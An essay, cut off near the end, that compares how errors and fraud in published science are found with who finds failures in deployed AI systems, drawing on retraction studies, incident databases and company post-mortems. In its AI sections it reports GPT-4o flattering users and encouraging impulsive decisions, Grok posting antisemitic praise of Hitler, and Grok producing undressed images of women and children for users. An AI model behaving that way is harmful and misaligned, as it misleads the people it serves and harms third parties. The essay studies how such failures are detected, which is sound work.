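# Who finds failures in deployed AI systems, judged by how errors are found in science

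## What it means to find a failure

Some published research is wrong, for example because a scientist mislabelled a column of data or because the patients in a trial never existed. When a journal decides that readers can no longer rely on a paper, it can formally withdraw it, which is called a retraction. Retraction Watch, a news site that follows such cases, reported a count of over 68,000 retractions in its *Weekend reads* column. Each retraction has a dated paper, a notice with a later date, and sometimes a public comment from whoever first saw the problem. Researchers can use these records to study who catches errors in science and how long it takes.

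AI systems in everyday use also fabricate information, write flawed code and give misleading advice, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. These failures are less well documented than errors in science. Companies record much of the repair work in internal documents that they never publish, a gap that *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) acknowledges in its own data on responses to AI incidents. What does become public comes mostly from outside the companies. Internal monitoring caught only 24 of the 480 cases in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026). Together, the two records raise the question of who finds failures in deployed AI systems, and what the way errors are found in science implies for finding more of them sooner.

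A failure is behaviour of an AI system in use, or content of a published paper, that is wrong or harmful by the standard its maker accepts. Disagreeing with that standard doesn't make something a failure. For example, if a company builds a chatbot to refuse gambling tips, a refusal may annoy a customer, but it isn't a failure. An incident is a failure that has caused harm or come close to it, counted as one event. This definition is hard to apply because, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, nobody has settled whether the same failure recurring across many users is one incident or many. A flaw is a repeatable weakness in an AI system that someone can report before it causes an incident.

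### Five steps, five people

In an invented case, a hospital buys an AI system that condenses doctors' notes into discharge letters. On 3 March the developer ships an update, and from then on the system sometimes drops the word "half" from "half a tablet". On 20 March a pharmacist outside the hospital sees a letter with twice the usual dose and phones the ward, where a nurse corrects the letter and assumes a tired doctor made the mistake. On 14 April a records clerk at the hospital compares a pile of odd letters with the original notes and realises that every error came after the update. The hospital's safety officer writes to the developer on 16 April. The public first hears of the problem on 2 June, when a newspaper reports that a patient collapsed after taking a double dose. The developer's engineers fix the system on 9 June.

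This case involved five steps that people often treat as one. The pharmacist noticed that something was wrong. The clerk attributed the problem to the AI system. The safety officer reported it to a party that could act, the newspaper disclosed it to the public, and the engineers corrected it.

Readers of the newspaper would credit its reporter with discovering the failure, the hospital could fairly name its clerk, and the developer's own account might well begin with the safety officer's letter. Comparing cases requires choosing a single step, and the earliest is the most useful. The finder is therefore the person, group or automated monitor that first notices a failure, whoever later announces it. In the hospital case the finder is the pharmacist, who works for neither the hospital nor the developer, so this is external detection. If the clerk had spotted the pattern first, it would have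 been internal detection, meaning discovery by the organisation that made or runs the system.

The dates give two delays. Detection delay runs from the start of the failure (for a paper, from publication) until someone first notices it, which took 17 days in this case. Correction delay runs from then until the fix, withdrawal or retraction, which took another 81 days. Treating the first person to notice a failure as its finder has a drawback, because someone who doesn't know the cause may change very little. The pharmacist's call corrected one letter, but the software kept doubling doses because nobody had yet connected the errors with the update.

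One person can also take several of the steps at once. A scientist who spots the same photograph under two different labels in a paper and posts both images online has noticed, attributed and disclosed the problem, but someone else still has to correct it.

### How a published paper gets corrected

Correction often starts with a comment on PubPeer, a public website where anyone, named or not, can discuss a published paper. It suits sleuths, people who search papers for errors or fraud, usually unpaid and outside any official body. According to PubPeer's *Frequently asked questions*, comments must rest on publicly verifiable facts, and the site alerts the authors but does not judge who is right. A reader can also write to the journal. *What to do if you suspect fabricated data*, a flowchart from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, tells the editor to ask the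 author for an explanation and, if the answer is unsatisfactory, to ask the author's institution to investigate. The Office of Research Integrity's *Honest Error* (2025) describes the process for US biomedical research funded by the Public Health Service. The institution first holds an inquiry, normally within 90 days, to decide whether the allegation has enough substance for a full investigation. Only that investigation can end in a finding of misconduct. Meanwhile the journal can publish an expression of concern, which warns readers that a paper is in serious doubt while the facts remain unsettled. The last resort is retraction. *Scientific Misconduct*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), asks that the notice explain the reason and link to the paper. The paper itself stays available with a clear label. Ideally the authors retract it themselves,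 but an editor can do so alone.

A minor error that doesn't change a paper's conclusions calls for a published correction rather than a retraction, according to Science Editor's summary of the 2025 rules, *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*.

A case can stall at every handover in this chain. According to *A randomised investigation of journal responses to academic and journalist enquiry* (Bolland, Avenell and colleagues, 2018), someone raised concerns about the Japanese anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii in 2000, but public confirmation of the fraud came only in 2012. The 2025 guidelines advise editors not to let a slow institution or an uncooperative author hold up a retraction, and recommend an expression of concern when resolving a credible doubt will take several months. In Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and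 more*, Andrew Grey, a sleuth at the University of Auckland, welcomed the change but called the advice on timing too vague.

The same guidelines permit, but do not require, a retraction notice to name the outsider who raised the concern, if that person agrees. Nancy Chescheir, who chairs the committee, complained that some notices contain only a statement that the journal has retracted the paper. Even in science, which keeps a dated public record, the official notice may leave out who found the problem.

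Whether a paper is wrong is a separate question from why it is wrong. US rules define research misconduct as fabrication (making data up), falsification (altering or misreporting data) or plagiarism, and they exclude honest error and differences of opinion. To tell honest error from misconduct, the Office of Research Integrity suggests that an institution check whether the problem is a single occurrence or part of a pattern across a scientist's papers, and whether most of the errors pushed the data towards the hypothesis. If the institution concludes that the mistake was honest, it may close the case.

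Under the older committee guidelines that Bolland and colleagues summarise, clear evidence of unreliable findings calls for retraction whether the cause was misconduct or honest error. The 68,000 retractions are therefore not a count of frauds. Someone outside the laboratory can show that two images match but usually can't show what the author intended, which limits what they can properly claim. PubPeer forbids allegations of misconduct altogether, partly because it may have to defend a comment in a defamation case.

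### How an AI failure becomes public

The search for a failure often begins with a user's complaint. In early March 2026 the AI developer Anthropic started looking into reports that Claude Code, its programming assistant, had become worse. Users swapped examples on X, GitHub and Reddit, and by 16 April the complaints were in the news. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) quoted a senior director at the chipmaker AMD who said the system had regressed too far to do complex engineering. A week later, in a post-mortem titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes: a lower default for how hard the model thinks, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to keep its answers short. Neither staff use nor internal tests had reproduced the problems at first, and the company thanked the users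 whose reports allowed it to find them. The last fix had gone out on 20 April. A failure may then be recorded in an incident database, a public catalogue of AI incidents that draws mostly on news reports.

The AI Incident Database would probably leave this episode out by default. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to exclude degraded performance unless a source documents meaningful consequences. A reader who relied on the database alone could miss a failure that many users noticed, discussed publicly and got fixed.

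Volunteers submit articles, court filings and other documents to the AI Incident Database, and editors group everything about one event into one record. To qualify, an event must involve alleged harm or near harm that would probably not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Editors record allegations without ruling on each factual claim. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports more than 750 incidents, and Mengesha, Owen and colleagues counted 1,460 in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026). Of the 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors.

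The other large catalogue runs almost automatically. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and language models that pick out events where AI caused harm (incidents) or plausibly could (hazards). Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents there, about six times the other database's total. Part of the gap arises because the monitor attaches articles to an event for only four days, so a later article about the same event can start a second entry. Rising totals are also hard to interpret, because more harm, more use of AI and more press attention all increase them.

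### Six filters between a harm and a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public database as a funnel with six filters. The harm must occur and be detectable (detection), and someone must recognise it as an AI failure (attribution). A record must exist and survive (recording), and it must reach someone willing to report it (disclosure and reporting). The database must then pick up the report (capture), and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident (scope).

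In the hypothetical hospital case, the failure would have stopped at attribution if people had accepted the ward's explanation that a doctor was tired. It would have stopped at recording if the hospital had deleted the original notes. A confidentiality clause with the developer might have stopped it at the fourth filter, and coverage only in a small local paper might have stopped it at the fifth.

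The biases at each filter multiply, so small differences become large ones. Suppose, with made-up figures, that an eye-catching harm has a 90% chance of getting through each filter it reaches and a diffuse harm has a 50% chance. After six filters, about 53% of the eye-catching harms remain and under 2% of the diffuse ones. The database then holds eye-catching harms at 34 times the rate of diffuse ones, though their chances at each filter differ by less than a factor of two. Nobody has measured the real figures, but the direction of the bias is clearer. Mengesha and colleagues expect a database to pick up an American chatbot's shocking answer that spreads online, but to miss a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that marks down everyone in certain postcodes until the lender quietly replaces it.

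A failure can therefore be missing from a database because nobody has found it yet, or because whoever found it, perhaps a clerk or a company engineer, did not pass it on. The undetected share is the fraction of all failures in the first group. No database can separate the two groups, because it has no entry for either.

Whether an incident counts as a failure also depends partly on whether the system malfunctioned or a person misused it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats these as separate categories of risk. A legal drafting tool that invents a precedent has malfunctioned, whereas a fraudster who clones a voice to empty someone's bank account has misused a tool that may have worked as designed. Atherton and McGregor include both kinds of incident in their database and warn that the categories can overlap. If a developer forbids impersonation and its system clones the voice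 anyway, the case is both misuse and a failure by the developer's own standard. Without such a rule, the fraud would not be a failure in that sense, though the victim would lose the same money.

Malfunctions tend to happen in front of someone with a reason to complain, such as a lawyer who cites a precedent supplied by an AI system that opposing counsel then cannot find. With misuse, the person who knows most about what the system did is hiding it. A victim deceived by a synthetic voice may never learn that a machine made it. Mengesha and colleagues note that attackers don't disclose their attacks and that failed attacks go unreported.

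## Who finds errors and fraud in published research

Several groups can catch errors or fraud in a paper. The authors know the work best, and their students and colleagues know parts of it. Before publication, the journal sends the manuscript to reviewers, usually two or three experts in the field, who advise whether to publish it. Afterwards anyone can read the paper, and other scientists can try to repeat the experiment. Researchers have counted how often some of these groups start a retraction or report a problem before one, and the results depend on what is wrong with the paper.

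These counts cover only the errors that journals acted on. Serge Horbach, who studies peer review, pointed out in Retraction Watch's *Which kind of peer review is best for catching fraud?* (2018) that journals retract a small and unknown proportion of the articles with severe problems. He compared retractions to arrests, which can rise because crime is rising or because the police are more active. Publishers' retraction rates are hard to interpret for the same reason. In *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026), Oppenlaender calculated about 4 retractions per 10,000 publications at Elsevier and 320 at Hindawi. Hindawi may have published worse papers, retracted them more thoroughly, or both.

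### Honest errors and their authors

For honest error, the most useful count comes from *The epidemiology of errors in data capture, management, and analysis* (Baldridge, Bellinger and colleagues, 2024). The researchers started with 21,252 records in the Retraction Watch database and kept studies that involved patients or connected laboratory findings to medicine. Excluding any that the database linked to gross misconduct left 884 retraction notices. Authors started the process in 358 cases (40%), and in another 277 (31%) the journal didn't state who started it. The true share for authors is therefore between 40% and 72%, and it is 59% among the notices that state who started the process. The abstract gives 58%, but that figure counts notices that list the authors among those formally retracting the article, and some journals routinely list authors, editors and publisher there.

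Many of the mistakes would be hard for an outsider to see. One team had accidentally swapped its experimental and control groups, and another had entered the wrong data for six subjects. A reader who sees only the averages in a published table can't tell that two groups were swapped, but an author who reopens the spreadsheet for the next study can. Most of the papers gave outsiders little else to check. Of the 786 articles that Baldridge and colleagues read in full, 698 (89%) didn't say whether anyone else could get the data.

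But some of the 358 who started retractions probably didn't find the error themselves. A reader may have written to them first, and Baldridge and colleagues add that a university's rules may oblige authors to ask for a retraction. Some of the errors may also have been misconduct. The team suspected that authors sometimes reported data as "lost" to cover up a fabricated figure, and that "unreliable data" could be a euphemism for falsification, but they could exclude only cases already recorded as misconduct. No count includes authors who spot a mistake and keep quiet about it.

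### Fraud and the people close to it

An author who has made up data wants to hide it, so the people best placed to notice are those who work nearby. In *Scientific Misconduct and the Myth of Self-Correction in Science* (2012), the social psychologists Wolfgang Stroebe, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears examined how fraud cases in psychology and other disciplines had come to light. They concluded that most frauds surface through whistleblowers with inside information.

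Stroebe and his co-authors used a convenience sample of cases they could readily find. It probably overrepresents frauds reported by insiders, because the best-documented frauds are those that a university investigated, and a university is more likely to investigate when a member of its own staff complains. The paper also appeared in the year that PubPeer opened, so its cases come almost entirely from a time when outsiders had nowhere obvious to post what they saw. The review *Addressing researcher fraud* (2024) also describes whistleblowing by someone close to the research as the most common source of first allegations, but it cites Stroebe and his co-authors for this, along with a 2016 article, so it isn't a separate count.

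The case that prompted their paper shows how an insider can detect fraud that a reader can't. Diederik Stapel was a prominent social psychologist at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. He would plan an experiment with a colleague, down to the questionnaires, and then claim to run it at a school or university where he had special arrangements. According to Science's *Dutch 'Lord of the Data' Forged Dozens of Studies* (2011), the experiments never took place, and Stapel gave his collaborators invented data. Many of his doctoral students graduated without running an experiment. Colleagues or students who asked for the raw data got excuses, and sometimes threats and insults. In late August 2011, after months of watching him, three young researchers in his department took their suspicions to its head. The university suspended him within weeks. Willem Levelt, who chaired the inquiry, wrote in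 a letter to The Psychologist (2013) that the final count was 55 fraudulent publications out of 137, with serious evidence of fraud in another 10.

Others had noticed problems in Stapel's data before the three researchers who exposed his fraud. *Falende wetenschap*, the inquiry's final report (Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees, 2012), records that three other young researchers had warned faculty managers about irregularities in his datasets, and that two professors had remarked that his data were too good to be true. None of this led to action. Whoever first found the fraud was therefore probably among those five, though the three who exposed it usually get the credit. *Science* reported that Stapel's colleagues used "too good to be true" as a compliment to his skill.

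Insiders have access, but they often depend on the person they suspect. The committees noted that the three whistleblowers had much to lose, and that the earlier group had taken the same risk without result.

Surveys suggest that scientists often notice misconduct that nobody reports. Daniele Fanelli's *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (2009) pooled surveys of scientists, five of which asked what respondents had done about misconduct they had witnessed. Someone had taken action in only about half of the alleged cases. In one of these surveys, covering 115 cases, the respondent had reported the suspected misconduct in 24% of cases and somebody else had done so in 33%, which leaves about two in five with no known report. In another, 29% of the cases known to respondents had never come to light. Respondents may have been wrong about some of what they saw, but these cases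 still don't count as undetected, because a colleague had noticed each one.

### Strangers who read the published paper

Readers with no connection to a laboratory can't know what happened there, but they don't need the author's goodwill either. In *The role of PubPeer in retractions of highly-cited articles*, the psychologist Dorothy Bishop (2026) measured how often such readers raise a problem before a journal acts. She took 800 papers with at least 100 citations each that journals had retracted or otherwise withdrawn between 2021 and 2025. She read the PubPeer comments on them, because many comments only record a retraction. She expected 10 to 20% of the papers to have a comment from before the journal acted, but found one on 58%.

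A small number of people did much of this work. Bishop could only estimate how many, because many commenters use pseudonyms and some choose a new one for every post. She counted the first comment on each paper. Among commenters with a stable name, the ten most active were each first on 9 to 50 papers and together accounted for 27% of the sample, or roughly 216 papers. If some of them also posted under other names, their share is higher. Outside scrutiny of influential papers apparently depends a good deal on about ten people continuing to comment.

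A comment that comes before a retraction didn't necessarily cause it. The commenter may have written privately to the journal months earlier, so the editor was already investigating when the comment appeared. A university may have started investigating the author because a student complained. An obvious error can also prompt one reader to post on PubPeer and another to write to the editor, so the journal might have retracted the paper without the comment. Bishop recorded the order of events but doesn't report whether each journal retracted the paper for the problem the commenter raised. She also doesn't give the share of highly cited papers still in good standing that have comments, which would show how unusual 58% is.

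Also, some commenters may not have been outsiders. An anonymous comment on a supervisor's paper, for example, may come from a worried doctoral student. The 58% can also miss cases in which a sleuth wrote only to the editor, since those reports don't appear on the site. It is best read as the share of these withdrawals in which someone had publicly raised a concern before the journal acted.

Some evidence suggests that publicity itself helps. Paul Brookes's *Internet publicity of data problems in the bioscience literature* (2014) found that papers whose data problems had been discussed online were more likely to be corrected or retracted. This is also a correlation, and the problems people chose to publicise may have been the clearest ones. Bishop responds to doubts about the commenters' accuracy by arguing that journals are reluctant to retract papers, since a retraction takes work, may embarrass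 them and may bring a lawsuit from the author, so when a journal does retract one, somebody has usually checked the complaint.

Her figures provide little evidence about obscure papers. She left out papers with fewer than 100 citations because reading the comments would have been a huge task, and because many of these papers came from paper mills, businesses that sell fake manuscripts. Journals often retract paper-mill articles in large batches. The people who first notice a fake article that almost nobody has read may differ from those who first notice a flaw in a famous paper.

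The sleuths come from varied backgrounds. Undark's *The Rise of the Science Sleuths* describes a 2023 gathering in Prague that included the microbiologist Elisabeth Bik, a retired perceptual psychologist from New Zealand and a financial adviser from the Seattle area. Some specialise in statistics and others in images. Using only the published images, Bik and her co-authors reported in 2016 that nearly 800 of the 20,621 papers they had examined, almost 4%, contained problematic figures.

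The financial adviser, Kevin Patrick, helped to expose problems in one of the most cited papers in Alzheimer's research. The paper, published in Nature in 2006 and cited more than 2,300 times, reported that mice with high levels of a particular form of the protein amyloid beta lost memories. Patrick has no scientific background and says he is not especially interested in the science, but he had taught himself to recognise altered images by following experienced sleuths online. Around 2021 he began looking through Alzheimer's papers, thought some image backgrounds looked artificial, and saw that other sleuths had noticed similar problems in work by the same author, Sylvain Lesné. In 2022 Matthew Schrag, a neurologist at Vanderbilt University, found the 2006 paper while searching PubPeer for Alzheimer's papers that others had flagged, to test his own method of analysing images. He reported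 his concerns to Nature and the US government, which had funded the work, and then to Science, which asked image experts to check his conclusions and published the story that July. Nature retracted the paper in June 2024.

Several people seem to have found the paper's problems independently. None of them worked in the laboratory that produced it.

Bishop's result and the conclusion that insiders expose most fraud can both be true, because the two studies count different things. Stroebe, Postmes and Spears counted cases of fraud, each of which can involve dozens of papers, while Bishop counted individual papers, including some retracted for honest error. If the Stapel affair had fallen within her sample, one complaint from three insiders could have accounted for dozens of entries. The date also matters, because by 2021 outsiders had a public place to comment and years of practice.

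### Why peer review catches little fraud

Reviewers see a paper before publication, so they can stop an error from reaching print. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The effectiveness of peer review in identifying issues leading to retractions*, studied 260 reviews of 160 papers that journals later retracted. The reviews came from Publons, a website where reviewers could choose to record their work. Coders compared each review with the reason for the retraction and found that reviewers had missed the problem in 192 reviews (74%). Reviewers had recommended rejection in 21 reviews (8%) and acceptance with at most minor changes in 128 (49%). In 27 reviews, they had praised the part of the paper that later led to its retraction.

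Reviewers caught problems with results, data and methods more often than plagiarism. When a journal had retracted a paper because of its results, 36% of the reviews had raised the issue, and the figures for data and methods were only slightly lower. For plagiarism, it was 11 of 103 reviews. A reviewer can judge whether a control group makes sense by reading the manuscript, but has to know the source, or search for it, to spot a copied paragraph. Reviewers who spotted the problem also had more experience, averaging 6.1 years of reviewing against 4.4 for those who missed it, and were more likely to have reviewed similar work.

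Journals sometimes published a paper even after a reviewer had spotted a problem. In one case, a reviewer remarked that protein bands in different images looked very similar, and the journal later retracted the paper for image manipulation.

This sample contains only papers that passed peer review, so it can't be used to estimate what proportion of fraud peer review stops. Reviewers would look careless in it even if they had blocked nine out of ten flawed manuscripts. The sample also includes only one review for 102 of the 160 papers, and a second reviewer may have seen what the first one missed.

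However, a manuscript rejected for fraud can still be published elsewhere. In one account that Brookes includes, a reviewer found fabricated data in a manuscript, and the journal rejected it. Another journal then published it with some of the problem data still in it. The new editor knew the history but refused to question the authors unless the reviewer agreed to be named. The reviewer declined because the lead author sat on a panel that judged the reviewer's grant applications.

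Fraud is hard for reviewers to detect because they normally assume the experiment took place and ask whether it supports the conclusion. Someone inventing data can supply the sensible design, plausible effect and tidy table that reviewers look for. Reviewers may be harder on an honest scientist with a messy result.

People disagree about how much Stapel's reviewers could have noticed. The committees considered his fabrications fairly crude, and found improbable effect sizes and other statistical oddities in many of the datasets. They concluded, in a passage quoted by BioEdge, that virtually none of these had been noticed before. *The Levelt critique of social psychology is "sloppy science"*, an opinion piece in Tilburg's university newspaper, Univers, objected that the committee members already knew that most of the work was fraudulent, whereas the reviewers were judging a star scientist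 with an unblemished reputation.

This is a largely convincing defence of the reviewers. Each of them saw a manuscript or two, while the committees had a team of statisticians, all of Stapel's work and a partial confession. It is a much weaker defence of the managers who had heard from three junior researchers about specific irregularities in the data. The University of Groningen's *Stapel fraud case a catalyst for integrity discussion* (2012) reports the committees' broader conclusion that the failure of science in the circles around Stapel contributed significantly to the late discovery of the fraud.

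### Why replication rarely exposes fraud

Replication, in which other scientists repeat an experiment, seems like a better test because an invented result may not appear when someone else runs the experiment, though colleagues who failed to reproduce Stapel's findings tended to blame themselves, according to Science.

This was a reasonable reaction, because honest findings also fail to replicate. The first result may have been a fluke, the second team may have recruited different people, or someone may have made a mistake. A single failure is weak evidence of fraud, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 1% of papers rest on fabricated data, and that 80% of those papers and 50% of honest ones fail when someone repeats the experiment. Among 10,000 papers, 80 of the 100 fraudulent ones fail, along with 4,950 of the 9,900 honest ones. Fraudulent papers make up 80 of the 5,030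 failures, so a failed replication raises the probability of fraud from 1% to only 1.6%, which is too low to justify an accusation.

The result depends mostly on how often honest work fails. If only 10% of honest papers failed, fraud would explain about 7.5% of the failures. Replication should therefore detect fraud better in fields where sound results are easy to reproduce. In every field, it also misses fabricated results that happen to be correct, because other laboratories will confirm them.

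Replication is more useful against honest error than against fraud, especially when the original team does it. Some of the retractions Baldridge and colleagues studied happened because investigators regenerated their data and got different results. They could go back to their notebooks, samples and code to find out why. An outsider with the same contradictory result usually has only the published methods section, and may not publish the failed replication.

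### Which finder for which failure

Who finds a problem seems to depend more on where the evidence is than on whether the author was honest. When a journal says who started a retraction for honest error, it was usually the author, and the evidence of a swapped column or a miscoded variable is usually in the author's own files. Colleagues and students are the most likely to catch invented experiments, because they are in a position to notice that the work never happened. A student can wonder why nobody has met the schoolchildren who supposedly filled in the questionnaires, while a reader sees only an ordinary description of a sample. Strangers do best with evidence in the paper itself, such as a duplicated image, a copied passage or numbers that can't all be true.

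These categories overlap. A duplicated image can be an honest mistake, and a sleuth will find it just as easily whether or not it was deliberate. Baldridge and colleagues excluded gross misconduct from their sample, and 246 of the remaining notices (28%) mentioned an image or a figure, so readers could have seen some of those errors themselves. Some fabricated data can also be detected from the published paper. Anyone who knew how to look could have found Stapel's improbable effect sizes, but the universities' statisticians checked all his work only after three junior researchers had reported him.

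## Who finds failures in deployed AI systems

AI systems leave no public record comparable to that of scientific retractions, so counts of who finds their failures rely mostly on press reports. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, published in May 2026, provides the most direct count, sorting 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database by how they came to light. Internal monitoring detected 24 of them (5%). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or court cases exposed the other 456 (95%), but the paper doesn't divide that total among them.

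### How the researchers arrived at 5%

The study began with 1,365 records. Keeping only incidents from 2020 onwards that had some relevance to how companies oversee AI after release left 1,123. Excluding malicious misuse and pure misinformation cut the sample to 568. Two more rounds of reading removed scams, impersonations, copyright disputes and other cases of little relevance, leaving 480.

Leaving out misuse may have lowered the share of failures found internally. A company can see in its own logs that someone is using its chatbot to plan a cyberattack, while the target sees only the attack. Mengesha and colleagues cite several reports in which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic describe malicious use of their own models. Misuse may be the kind of failure that companies most often find and report themselves.

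Software did most of the coding. Each record had a label for detection method, and a program searched the press reports for words related to monitoring, investigations, recalls and similar measures. The researchers wanted to know whether the public evidence showed that companies were meeting duties such as the one in Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep monitoring them after release.

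A keyword search can easily misclassify incidents. An article that quotes a company's promise to improve its monitoring would match a search for "monitoring" even if the monitoring missed the failure. The researchers left a comparison between their automated coding and expert judgement to future work, so the coding's error rate is unknown. There are so few internal cases that even a small error rate could change their share substantially. If 12 of the 480 incidents had the wrong detection label, the true internal share could be as low as half the reported figure or as high as one and a half times it.

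The paper's most striking result needs similar caution. Of the 24 incidents that companies detected themselves, 87.5% showed at least partial compliance with Article 72, against 5.3% of the others. But the Article 72 score gave companies some credit for monitoring when they detected their own incidents, so some of the gap is built into the measure. Under a voluntary US framework, where the score also covered matters such as recalls and public communication, the gap was much smaller, at 95.8% against 58.1%.

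### Why companies may find far more than 5%

Suppose an AI system has 1,000 failures. The developer finds and fixes 900 of them but tells the public about only five. Outsiders find the other 100, and 95 of those reach the press. A database of every public case would then have 100 entries, five of them found by the developer. Judging by the database, the developer found 5% of the failures, but it actually found 90%.

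Now suppose a careless developer finds only 50 of the 1,000 failures and again publicises five, while outsiders find the other 950, of which 95 reach the press. The database looks the same as before, but this time its 5% figure matches the developer's true share of the failures found.

The difference is how much more likely an outsider's discovery is to become public than the developer's own. With the careless developer, both have a 10% chance. With the diligent one, an outsider's discovery has a 95% chance and the developer's about 0.6%, a ratio of 171. The true odds that the developer found a failure equal the odds in the database multiplied by this ratio. In the real sample the odds are 24 to 456, or 1 to 19, so if the ratio were 19, companies would be finding half of all discovered failures.

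Nobody has measured the ratio, but it is probably well above 1, because a company has little reason to publicise a fault it has already repaired, while a victim often has good reason to complain. Coding errors aside, 5% is therefore best read as a minimum. The researchers acknowledge that the database probably underrepresents incidents that companies detect and resolve before the public hears of them.

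Incident counts also understate internal detection, because a failure that the developer catches early enough never qualifies as an incident. Judging a company's monitoring would also require knowing how many failures it caught in time. The count does support the narrower conclusion that when an AI failure has harmed someone and become public, the company's own monitoring is rarely on record as having found it.

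### How entries reach the database

The way incidents enter the database also favours failures found by outsiders. Mengesha and colleagues learned from corresponding with contributors that most submit an incident after reading an article about it, although some set up keyword alerts or search actively. Incidents therefore usually enter the database only after a journalist has covered them, and journalists don't cover faults that companies fix quietly.

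Entries can also represent very different amounts of harm. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The editors point out that this could count as one incident or as one for each family, but crashes involving the same model of self-driving car often have separate entries. If the researchers had counted victims instead of entries, they might have found a quite different split between internal and external detection, though it isn't obvious which share would have grown.

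### Failures that users notice

Post-mortems, the explanations that companies publish after a fault, sometimes show what staff knew before the public complained. Companies probably write them mostly when customers are already angry, so post-mortems overrepresent failures that users noticed. They are still the best available evidence of what was happening inside the companies.

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff spent the next two days watching early usage, user feedback and internal signals. By Sunday 27 April they had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. They changed the model's standing instructions that night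 and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

It is hard to say who found this failure. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though some of them were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. The company had no pre-release test for sycophancy, or excessive agreeableness. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who had tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

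If the testers count as the finders, the failure was found internally before the public saw the update. If they noticed only a vague symptom, the finders were the users or staff who first recognised the flattery that weekend, and OpenAI's account doesn't distinguish between them. Journalists came later, and the software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on 30 April that several had already contacted him about the story.

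Users' approval was also part of the cause, because OpenAI had added their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and people often give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. Asking users whether they like an answer can therefore hide a failure that the same users would recognise if they read a few conversations critically.

Anthropic's problems with its Claude models in August and September 2025 were hard to recognise because they affected only some requests. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs. One sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, on 31 August. Another corrupted some of the output. The third was a fault in the software that helps select the most probable next words. Users complained that answers were getting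 worse, but at first the complaints looked like normal variation. In *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, Anthropic dates the longest-running bug from 5 August to 4 September and credits detailed community reports with helping to isolate the problems.

Anthropic had the faulty answers on its own servers, but its engineers failed to recognise the pattern for two reasons. Its tests missed what users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, according to the company's post-mortem, quoted in Willison's blog post *Anthropic* (2025). The company's privacy rules also limited when engineers could read conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Those rules protect users, but they also make user complaints one of the few ways for engineers to see the fault. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality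 drop*, the company admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

Much the same thing happened with Claude Code in spring 2026. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the assistant's default effort. Its own tests had shown that quality would drop slightly, but it thought faster answers were worth it. Users disagreed, and the company restored the old setting on 7 April. The bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning was harder for staff to notice. It was introduced on 26 March and affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Anthropic says an internal experiment and an unrelated display change made the bug hard to reproduce, even when staff tested the public version. Finding the cause took more than a week.

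The AI Incident Database normally leaves out degraded performance, so the 95% probably doesn't include these two clear examples of users finding a failure.

Users noticed offensive posts by Grok much faster. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies to people publicly on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), a statement on Grok's account that day described the steps xAI had taken "since being made aware of the content" and thanked X's users for helping it identify problems. xAI later blamed an update containing outdated code, which had made the chatbot susceptible to extremist posts by X users, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. KEYT reported that the update was active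 for 16 hours, so people must have noticed the posts within that time.

xAI also had an earlier warning. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, describe a change to Grok's standing instructions in May 2025 that led it to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company had therefore already seen a small change to the system spread offensive material across its replies.

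Anyone on X could read Grok's posts and judge them at a glance, but each Claude user saw only their own conversations and had to compare them with better ones they remembered. This probably explains much of why Grok's failure was found within hours while Claude's took weeks.

### Harm that victims, journalists and courts expose

Some failures give the user what they want but harm someone else. From late December 2025, people on X asked Grok to undress women and children in ordinary photographs. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* says users discovered the chatbot could do this, but many of them wanted the images and had no reason to report a fault.

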